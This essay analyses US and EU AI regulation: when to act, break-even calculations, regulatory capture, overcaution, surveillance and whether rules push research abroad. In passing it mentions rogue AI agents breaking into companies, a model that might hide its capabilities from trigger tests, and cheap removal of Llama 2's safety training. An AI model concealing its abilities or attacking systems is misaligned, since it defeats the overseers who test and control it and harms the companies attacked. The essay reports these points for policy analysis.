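Resilience also requires a government that can pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is bad at this. In May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides support. Waiting to restrict the research has no benefit unless Congress funds the defences in the meantime.

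### Too early and then too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which could still have influenced how the car developed but thought the most serious problem with cars was dust from untarred roads.

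The Collingridge dilemma does not favour either side. It gives a reason to wait, because a new technology's effects are hard to predict, but also a reason to act early, because the technology is hard to change once it is widely used. Collingridge himself recommended decisions that are easy to correct later, and that advice applies to rules as much as to technologies.

AI may also leave less time than the car did. Goertzel and Pitt worried that treaty talks begun only after an "AGI Sputnik" would finish too late, and the response to the original Sputnik partly supports them. Congress created NASA to catch up with the Soviet Union within ten months of the launch in October 1957, but the two rivals didn't sign a treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit until 1967.

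Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause because no reliable method exists for predicting when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so a government that plans to stop just in time may stop too late. They also argue that a pause in 2030 would be harder to enforce than the same pause in 2027. Once a dangerous model exists, officials would have to control not only training but also who runs the model and for what, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. If the model can do AI research, it might find more efficient methods that make up for limits on hardware. Meanwhile, more chips will spread around the world, and governments that come to see AI as a military asset may build secret data centres.

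AP reports that a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in December for a halt to all frontier AI development, which its director believes would give Congress enough time to write good laws. A halt would remove the danger of waiting, but it would itself be one of the strongest rules anyone has proposed, and Congress would have to pass it in a hurry.

### Whether 2026 was a Sputnik moment

In a poll of 2,140 American adults on September 24–28, 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. But similar shares of both parties also wanted the government to make innovation a priority, and 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

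Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that dozens of lawmakers promoted AI proposals in September, after a researcher leaving Anthropic warned that the companies were building systems they would not be able to control. One Republican wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Some people who had been content to wait changed their minds. In *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (2026), a writer who had grown sceptical of AI's abilities after GPT-4 wrote that the earlier inaction was justifiable because nobody could tell which claims would hold up. After a summer of mathematical breakthroughs and rogue agents, he wanted voters and their representatives to take control at once.

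The midterm elections in November were much less like a Sputnik moment. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, but most voters seemed to be blaming the administration for high costs, according to the Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation of AI, but it also reports that 55% of voters in Ohio and 57% in Texas called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The two results are compatible, since a voter can consider several factors major. The questions also combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have been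 thinking of electricity bills, not AGI.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts about one similar alarm a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The 2026 alarm had a stronger basis than the letter, because agents had broken into real companies. It changed what politicians talk about, but as of December it has not led to a federal law on frontier models.

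A law may still be some way off. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in June 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until December 2028 because of its 18-month delay. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If the earliest of those dates proved right, Goertzel and Pitt's worry would be justified even though Congress had begun work almost immediately.

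### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show what the two sides would have to believe. Suppose a research rule written today has a 60% chance of being bad, and one written two years from now has a 20% chance, because legislators will know more. Waiting then reduces the chance of a bad rule by *d* = 40 percentage points. Let *C* be the damage a bad rule would do. Let *h* be the chance that irreversible harm occurs during the two years and that the rule would have prevented it, and let *L* be the loss if this happens.

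Acting now has an expected cost of 0.6*C*. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2*C* + *hL*. Acting now is therefore better when

*hL* > *dC*

If *h* is 1%, *L* must be more than 40 times *C* to justify acting now. If a bad rule costs $100 billion, the loss must exceed $4 trillion. A botnet that did a few hundred billion dollars of damage would not meet that threshold, but human extinction would.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, reduces *C*. If the $100 billion consists of $10 billion a year for ten years and the rule expires after three, a mistake costs $30 billion, and *L* only has to exceed $1.2 trillion. However, legislatures often renew such laws. Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then kept extending them, and some did not lapse until 2020. With an even chance that Congress would renew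 the research rule for the other seven years, the expected cost is $65 billion and the break-even loss is $2.6 trillion. Some harm would also outlast the rule. Scientists who left the field might not come back, and if the law had publicly named a dangerous method, people would still know the name after the law expired.

Forecasts of AGI mainly affect *h*, so two people who agree about the rule itself could still vote differently on it. Suppose both think that a system capable of irreversible harm would have a 10% chance of causing it, and that the rule would prevent the harm one time in five. If one of them thinks there is a 50% chance that such a system arrives within two years, her *h* is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. If the other puts the chance of arrival at 1%, his *h* is 0.02%, and he should act now only if *L* is more than 2,000 times *C*, or $200 trillion, which is well above the world's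 annual output.

Real forecasters disagree about as much as these two. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives Congress "maybe a year" to act. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had put the 50% date at 2060, so even researchers' long-range forecasts are unstable. Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook is so far from that of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, that their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) discusses why it is hard to find a middle ground.

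They would also object to the calculation because there are no past AGIs to count, so they consider the probabilities personal judgments with nothing solid behind them. They add that restricting who can build AI might make a catastrophe more likely by leaving everyone dependent on a few companies' models. In that case *h* would be negative, and no loss, however large, would justify the rule. This is a fair objection to anyone who puts 1% into the formula and treats the result as a finding. But a legislator who decides to wait is also making a judgment about *h*, even if she doesn't state it.

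The value of *d* is just as uncertain. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. In that case waiting improved the rule. But the first draft came right after a disaster, and a government that waits for an AI disaster may write its rules in the same mood. Waiting would then increase the chance of a bad rule, and acting early would be better even if *h* were zero.

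### Information first, rules on a trigger

A government that doesn't ban research can still collect information now and write rules that apply only after a stated capability appears. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), take roughly this approach to automated AI research. They would start by giving the government more information about what happens inside AI companies and more staff who can understand it. They would also set thresholds in advance for when automation becomes severely dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want to prepare early partly because they fear that a public backlash will produce crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

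People who disagree on most other points accept much of the first step. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems, which they expect to help however AI turns out. They complain that researchers know strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. Scher and colleagues would reach their proposed international halt in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries.

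In the second step, Congress could pass a statute that takes effect only when independent testers find that a model can complete month-long AI research projects without human help. Until then, the researcher would be free to develop her method. After that, her company would need approval before using the model to look for the next training method. The trigger depends on what a model can do rather than how it was built, so legislators would not have to guess which line of research will produce the capability.

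A badly written rule also has a lower expected cost if it starts out dormant. Suppose the trigger has a 20% chance of being reached before Congress next revises the law. In the earlier example, the expected cost of a bad rule then drops to a fifth, and the loss needed to justify acting now drops from 40*C* to 8*C*. But if the trigger comes too late half the time, *h* is halved and the required loss rises to 16*C*, which is still well below 40*C*.

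The main weakness of this approach is that its warning comes late. A test can find a dangerous capability only in a model that already exists, which is the reason Scher and colleagues give against waiting in general. A model might also hide what it can do, or a company might put off the test. Congress could require outsiders to test models at intervals during training and set the trigger well below the capability that people fear. But a lower trigger makes false alarms more likely, and a low enough one would put the rule into effect immediately.

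Fist and colleagues are themselves unsure that slowing AI research would do more good than harm, partly because a government might do it badly. Somebody would still have to choose the tests and set the triggers before they were needed. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress calls for a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research, which it considers too urgent to put off. Congress has tried AI working groups and new committees before, and according to Hindustan Times they produced little more than basic proposals and road maps.

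## How a regulator can fail or do harm

Fist and colleagues worry that a government might handle a slowdown in AI research badly. Even when the rules have a sensible aim, an agency has to write them, hire people who understand them, decide individual cases and catch violators. If Congress created an agency to license large training runs, the agency might work too slowly, refuse too much or approve the wrong things. It might also come to serve the companies it licenses, gather too much power, or drive out everyone except the largest companies. Many supporters of regulation accept that some of this would happen, and disagree with opponents mainly about whether having no agency would be worse.

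### Rules that arrive late

An American agency needs authority from Congress to restrict AI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that this authority must be clear when an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI models is such a question, and they find no existing agency with the power to do it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, can write voluntary standards but can't enforce them. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes, so a company could challenge any rule that stretched the wording of the law.

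Once an agency has the power to regulate, writing a rule can take most of a year. The agency must first gather evidence, because a court will strike down a rule that is "arbitrary or capricious". The White House budget office can then spend up to 90 days reviewing the draft. The public gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 on a complex rule. After the agency answers the comments and revises the draft, the budget office has up to 90 days for another review. If the reviews take their full time, these steps take 210 to 360 days, not counting the research and drafting. If an agency had sent the White House a draft rule on containment on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the rule would have come out between mid-February and mid-July of 2027 on this schedule.

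Licensing also means asking companies for information. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies needs separate approval for its questionnaire. This can take 268 days, based on the steps Mark and Scher list, though they give a total of 208 because they leave out the 60-day final review. The agency might have to repeat the process whenever a new training method made its questions obsolete.

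Lawmakers in the European Union put deadlines in the AI Act itself and then had to move them. The rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is December 2, 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission's first draft, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which may be easier to put into practice because they apply to far fewer companies.

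Congress could let an American agency make rules faster. Existing law lets agencies skip public comment on military matters, on foreign affairs, in emergencies and for other "good cause", and Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey in which a third of federal rules had skipped it. But an agency that relies on these exceptions can lose in court. A judge blocked the mask mandate on public transport during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because the government had misused the good-cause exception, although other judges had upheld a 2003 rule that let officials revoke pilots' licences on security grounds. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to write exemptions for AI into the statute.

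### Capture by the companies

Skipping public comment would save time but might leave the agency more dependent on the companies for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied significantly more research and legal sources. An agency that stopped asking for comments would lose much of this evidence, while company lobbyists could still arrange meetings.

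Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it oversees more than the public. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory in 1971, thought regulation was usually "designed and operated primarily" for the industry's benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

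AI companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. An agency with few experts of its own might ask the companies how to test a model. They suggest the tests they already run, and the agency makes those tests the standard. The agency's staff also acquire skills that AI companies pay well for, so they have a reason not to offend a future employer.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews conducted in early 2024 with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, the experts said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, for example by telling officials that regulation would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China. In 13 they mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and in 10, influence over academics, who often depend on companies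 for money and computing.

Critics of licensing often fear that large companies will ask for strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three interviewees raised effects on competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Most also thought that companies had not yet captured American AI policy.

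These were opinions about a country with no AI regulator to capture, so they are weak evidence about how a working agency would behave. Lobbying has also grown since then. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that one in four federal lobbyists now works on AI.

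Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Claims that "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. It is questionable to count this claim as a sign of capture, because regulation sometimes does stifle innovation and people with no stake in the industry say so too. Birhane and colleagues also point out that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, openly called for deregulation in October 2025. The Commission proposed the high-risk postponement a month later, so lobbying may have contributed to the delay, as well as the missing standards.

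Industry groups can also warn of capture in order to prevent regulation altogether, a tactic described in *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on LessWrong. Groups outside the AI industry might capture an agency too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It says the greater risk comes from lawyers, teachers, the healthcare industry and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens. These groups would gain much more from capturing an agency with power over every use of AI than one that dealt only with the largest training runs.

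In replies to Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about whether supporters of regulation have taken regulatory capture seriously enough. Ngo, an AI researcher, said he had seen almost nothing written on how capture could increase the risk of catastrophe. Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, answered that he had often raised capture in their conversations, and thought he had even called it the most likely scenario. He feared that rules based on testing models and fixing the problems found would produce a "selective pause" that spared the biggest companies. Calling for a plain pause appealed to him because companies would find it harder to capture, though he thought some more complicated proposals were better and more likely to pass. At a minimum, he proposed requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. Outsiders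 would at least have a chance of noticing if a company weakened such a rule.

### Caution without a limit

The public blames officials mainly for accidents, so an agency tends to add a requirement after each one. Removing a requirement later is risky for the official who signs the order. Requirements can therefore pile up even if everyone at the agency is honest and competent.

Nuclear power is the usual example of regulation doing harm. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Critics blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing in 1975, and especially the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable". A commenter under *The Regulatory Option*, a LessWrong post that proposes a version of the Food and Drug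 Administration (FDA) for AI, argues that the principle has no stopping point, because whenever nuclear power becomes cheaper than its rivals, plant owners can afford more shielding, and so more shielding becomes reasonable.

The commenter's further claim that nobody weighs the costs against the benefits is not quite right. In 1975 the commission set a value of $1,000 on each person-rem (a unit of collective radiation exposure) that a safety measure avoids, and it has since raised the figure. Reactor orders were also in trouble before the new commission opened, which weakens the critics' case. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates later made long construction projects expensive.

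Regulation contributed to the rising cost of nuclear reactors, partly because requirements changed during construction and builders had to redo finished work. South Korea, which also has a nuclear regulator, repeated standard designs and built later reactors at stable or falling cost. An AI agency would find that hard to imitate because stable rules would soon be out of date. Keeping the rules current would subject companies to the same shifting requirements that hurt reactor builders.

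Congress could require the agency to estimate the harm a delay would do. Matthew Barnett proposed a test under Tabarrok's post. About 0.7% of people die each year, so even if AGI would end all deaths at once, a one-year pause would mean the deaths of about 0.7% of the people now alive, or some 56 million. For someone who cares mainly about those people, the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo accepted this test and thought a pause right around the arrival of AGI would pass easily, reducing the risk by at least ten points. Barnett, who put the total risk at not much more than 10%, doubted that a pause would help that much. The calculation can't settle their disagreement, but having to publish one would force the agency to quantify the benefits it was delaying.

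### Approval of the wrong things

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes its case through short invented stories. In one, Alice works on a company's safety team and has to get a model past a federal agency. The model breaks a rule on equal treatment because it is slightly worse than its predecessor at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice is much more worried about abilities that the agency doesn't test for because Congress passed the rules before a new technique existed. She has spent two months looking for dangerous abilities and found none. Her manager tells her to fix the face recognition or lose her job.

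Legislators have reasons to write rules of this kind, since they need votes from people with different complaints about AI, and a failure of face recognition is much easier to demonstrate than a risk of extinction. Tabarrok doubts that governments will deal well with existential risk, because politicians care mostly about what happens within their borders and terms of office. A commenter replied that companies care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners do think ahead, because a farmer who ruins his soil in his last season gets less when he sells the farm. That is true of damage to the owner's own property, but harm to other people lowers a company's share price only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it.

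Official approval can also make people less careful. Mark and Scher suggest aircraft certification as one model for AI licensing. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the work to Boeing. The pilots' manuals did not describe a new flight-control system, which later pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people. Airlines had little reason to look for the problem themselves, because the plane had been certified.

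Approval may also protect a company in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the FDA's approval of the device barred his state-law claims. If an AI licence had the same effect, the licensed company would lose much of the incentive to prevent harm that liability now gives it.

A reply under *The Regulatory Option* argues that a mistaken approval doesn't make an AI system more likely to go wrong, so some checking is better than none. This holds if companies keep doing their own tests, but in Alice's story the official tests replace better ones. Congress could reduce the danger by stating that a licence is no defence against a lawsuit. It could also make companies publish, as Kokotajlo suggests, what their systems can do, what goals and constraints they are supposed to have, and the reasons to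 believe these claims. Outside experts could then point out risks that the official tests missed.

### Surveillance and state power

To enforce a limit on training runs, an agency has to know where large groups of chips are and what they are computing. As better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, the agency has to watch smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps university laboratories and private computers. Its inspectors also learn what each company's best model can do. If AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a president could use the agency to decide who gets it, or to take it for the government.

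Officials sometimes use surveillance powers for more than their original purpose. A 2008 law lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In 2021 the Federal Bureau of Investigation searched the resulting data for information about Americans nearly 3 million times, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The bureau changed its search system and required more approvals only after years of criticism from judges and the public. These changes reduced the number of searches to about 57,000 by 2023.

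Ngo wrote in a comment on Tabarrok's post that rules strict enough to satisfy people who think extinction is very likely would themselves have a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The rules might lead to totalitarianism, or governments might be worse than companies at alignment. Another commenter thought the regulations most likely to be adopted would let powerful institutions continue their work in secret while everyone else stopped. He said he would prefer human extinction to a permanent totalitarian state.

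Others thought regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarian rule, supported a pause partly to allow more time to prevent AGI from strengthening totalitarianism. Kokotajlo pointed out that public reporting would make a secret AGI project much harder to run. Another commenter noted that leaving companies unregulated does nothing to stop governments from building their own AI, and that stopping them would take a law forbidding it.

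Defenders of an AI agency also point out that a regulator can slow a company down but has no power to take over its model and run it. Still, being able to refuse a licence gives officials strong leverage, which they could use to reward loyal companies. They already have some of this leverage without a licensing law, as when the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model in June 2026. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might restrain them more than the present arrangement does.

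The longer a government tries to hold back AI software that keeps getting cheaper to make, the more people it has to watch. The United States restricted nuclear power and built very few reactors for decades without becoming a police state, but a reactor is a large building that nobody can copy over the internet.

### Small firms and safety researchers

Complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one. A $10 million compliance department would take 0.05% of the income of a company that earns $20 billion a year, and half the income of one that earns $20 million. The small company may sell itself to a large one or leave the market.

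*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Losing some of these apps was probably good, since the law was meant to stop careless handling of personal data.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes a story in which regulation obstructs safety research. Two researchers want to study how a model works internally, but a regulatory agency refuses their requests for computing time without explanation. It quickly approves requests from big AI companies and military contractors, whose projects fit the official form and whose staff have known the regulators for years. In another story, a law against training large models without a licence shuts down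 open-source AI. Researchers lose models they could inspect internally, and the licensed companies' profits double.

A safety rule can interrupt safety work, as one did in medicine. Doctors at Johns Hopkins University and hospitals in Michigan tested a short checklist for inserting catheters in intensive care units, and bloodstream infections fell by up to 66%. In 2007 a federal office ruled that the project was research on human subjects and should have gone through a full ethics review, so the team stopped collecting data. The office relented early in 2008 after public criticism. The review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed for AGI could interrupt safety work in the same way.

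Congress can spare most small companies by regulating only very expensive training runs, as the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations does. This protects fewer of them if the agency has to keep lowering the threshold as training methods improve. An exemption for safety research is harder to write, because the same experiment can make a model both easier to understand and easier to improve. Any company would want to call its work safety research, and if the agency or the courts read the exemption narrowly to prevent this, they might also exclude genuine safety researchers.

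### When delay is the aim

*The Regulatory Option* recommends most of what these complaints describe. Its author thinks that AGI will almost certainly kill everyone if it arrives soon, and that regulation is good at stalling things. He therefore wants an agency with vague rules, broad powers and as much paperwork as possible. He thinks the bill should cover both Democrats' worries about discrimination and Republicans' worries about gender identity, for example, because compliance takes up time that companies would otherwise spend building AGI. He guesses that a sufficiently bloated bureaucracy would have at least a 5% chance of halting AGI indefinitely.

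His argument has some force given his premises. If AGI is likely to cause extinction, a few extra years justify a great deal of wasted paperwork, and the number of drugs that an FDA-like agency would delay hardly matters. He also expects officials who can't tell a dangerous project from a safe one to refuse both.

A bad agency might slow the wrong people. One commenter on the post warned that DeepMind could easily pay for compliance, while MIRI might find its research illegal. Another doubted this, because regulation usually begins where a product could harm customers, and MIRI doesn't sell products. That argument would be weaker under a law that regulated research directly.

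An agency that slows all AI work equally can leave safety research further behind. Suppose, for illustration, that companies need ten years to build a dangerous system and researchers need twelve to learn how to make it safe. The safety work is then two years late. If the agency makes everything take 20% longer, the companies need 12 years and the safety researchers 14.4, so the gap grows to 2.4 years. If it makes only the companies take 20% longer, both finish in 12 years. If it also makes safety research take 10% longer, it has to make the companies take 32% longer to close the gap.

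A deliberately clumsy bureaucracy that slowed all AI research equally would give people two more years before the dangerous system arrived. To make that system safer, the agency would have to distinguish safety research from other AI research, which such a bureaucracy is unlikely to do well. The plan also assumes that the work doesn't move to another country.

### Which faults depend on the measure

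Any regulator will be somewhat slow and open to capture. Even an agency that only collects incident reports needs time to write its forms, and it will probably need the AI companies' help to understand what went wrong. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical experts in government, independent funding for AI research and stricter ethics rules. These measures should reduce capture, but the agency will still depend on the companies because they know their own models best.

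Good drafting can reduce the false assurance that approval gives and the burden on small firms and safety researchers. A statute can keep companies liable after approval, exempt projects below a cost threshold, and give independent researchers access to computing. Some of these measures conflict with each other or with the purpose of the rule. A high threshold protects small firms but misses advanced work that efficient new methods make cheap. A fast procedure for updating the rules keeps them current but leaves outsiders less time to object.

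Excessive caution and state power do more harm when the measure is stronger. An agency that can only publish reports can't delay a medicine, however cautious its staff are. A licensing agency can, but the company it refuses will complain, and other people can then judge whether the refusal made sense. To enforce a research ban, officials have to find out what people are studying. The ban also prevents the experiments whose results might have shown that it was a mistake.

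## Whether rules move the work elsewhere

If Congress forbade a line of AI research, researchers might continue it in another country, in secret, or at home on their own computers. The rule would then hold back only those who obeyed it. This argument dates back to at least 2009, when Shulman reported in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* that several authors had called for regulation to slow the field down, and that others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it.

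The strength of the argument depends on where the work would go. A company that moves abroad needs a willing host country, electricity and a supply of chips. A secret project has to hide its electricity use, chips and staff. A hobbyist has no institutional oversight and little to hide, but can't buy much computing.

### Other countries

The technology investor Elad Gil wrote in *AI Regulation* (2023) that regulating AI in the United States "will just send it overseas". He compared AI to cryptocurrency, where even a company as careful about the law as Coinbase was considering leaving the country. Scherer, who favours regulation, conceded in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that AI development needed so little equipment that companies could easily move it offshore if the rules at home became too intrusive, and that many probably would.

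Frontier training now needs far more equipment than it did in 2016. If each H100 chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, finishing a run of 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in three months takes about 26,000 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000, so 26,000 would cost some $800 million, excluding the building. They would also draw roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. A company could rent or build this capacity abroad, but the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips and could refuse to supply a country that sheltered companies from American law. Gil himself supports export controls on advanced chip technology.

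A government can also regulate what companies sell within its borders. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. An American company that moved to Singapore would still want American customers, and Congress could bar it from selling to them unless it followed American rules on training.

Neither form of leverage works well against a research restriction, so the strictest rules are also the easiest to escape by moving. The researcher who invented the new training method needs only a handful of chips for a week. If American law forbade her experiment, she could repeat it in London or Toronto, and another government might welcome her.

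A foreign rival can gain even if no researchers or companies move abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Milder rules reduce the lead more slowly. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a licensing system makes them work at 80% of their former speed. Their lead shrinks by a fifth of a month every month, so a rival moving at full speed catches up after 30 months. The rival would probably slow down too, since it learns from the leaders' papers and can train on their models' answers. A country with a six-month lead can therefore require audits and tests without quickly losing it, but it would fall behind during a halt of several years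 unless its rivals joined.

### Secret projects

In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argues that governments could not verify an agreement to give up advanced AI. Building a nuclear bomb takes a few known technologies and a great deal of infrastructure, yet international institutions have struggled to police it. AI has many possible routes, some still undiscovered, and "can be done in a garage". He thinks a country would have trouble enforcing a ban even on its own residents, because the research pays so well.

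McGinnis also doubts that scientists would police themselves. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed that engineers swear something like a Hippocratic oath not to work on AI that could displace humanity. McGinnis answers that many would refuse, and that many governments would probably not let their scientists keep the oath, because advances in computing matter so much to national defence. Scientists who were free to keep it would probably still break it for the large rewards that private industry offers. Even a sincere scientist might break it by accident, because nobody can predict which discoveries will matter.

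In Brookings' *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, Kaushal and Nolan add that regulation would slow the teams that comply, so those that break the rules might reach superhuman AI first. An AI start-up looks like any other technology company from outside, and the two guessed in 2015 that dozens of concealed projects already existed. If the first superhuman system goes on to dominate, they write, regulation would be a "very bad trade".

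This argument leaves out the disadvantages of hiding. Suppose a company applying for a licence has 10,000 chips and needs three months for a training run. An unlicensed rival buys only 1,000 to avoid detection and needs 30 months for the same run. The rival finishes first only if the licence takes more than 27 months to get. It also can't advertise for staff, publish its results or openly sell the model. Kaushal and Nolan's worry is more serious for work that needs few chips, where hiding is only a small disadvantage.

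Scherer replied to McGinnis that AI can be developed secretly but mostly won't be. He saw large companies and governments taking over the field, and cited Google's $500 million purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014. He has been right about frontier models. But a large company can also hide a forbidden project among its legal ones, because inspectors who can see its data centre may still not know what the chips are computing.

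Governments could also catch a secret project through its staff. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to research towards superintelligence. Intelligence agencies could keep track of a group that size, interview its members and protect those who report violations. The count depends on which skills are considered necessary, though. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025, and most of their authors could presumably learn to work on a frontier model. The number of people will also matter less if AI systems take over more of the research, since a few people with enough chips could then do the work of many.

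States can hide more than companies can because they control the police and the inspectors. The essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* suggests that private developers might stay underground long enough to avoid a government takeover, but that better surveillance makes this less likely. Better surveillance does not reduce the chance that a government will run its own secret project.

### AGI in a garage

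When McGinnis wrote in 2010, an important AI experiment could be run in a house. Two years later, Alex Krizhevsky used two gaming cards in his bedroom at his parents' home to train the Toronto network that labelled photographs. Frontier models can no longer be trained this way. The 16-chip cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored would need nearly 400 years to perform 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 cost nearly $500 million.

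A model somewhat behind the frontier can cost much less to train. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost $5.6 million in rented computing, not counting earlier experiments. A rich individual could pay for that, but the run used 2,048 chips, which would not fit in a garage.

Hobbyists can use quite capable models without training their own, because companies publish the weights. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models on average. The gap was still noticeable a year later. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 in September 2026, while Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it presented as the best open-weight model. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single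 gaming graphics card could run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Changing such a model also takes little money or computation. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. In January 2025 a Stanford-led group fine-tuned an Alibaba model on 1,000 worked problems, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model at competition mathematics. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. By a rough calculation, Alibaba had used nearly 300,000 times as much computation to train the original model, so almost all of the ability came from a company that a government could have regulated.

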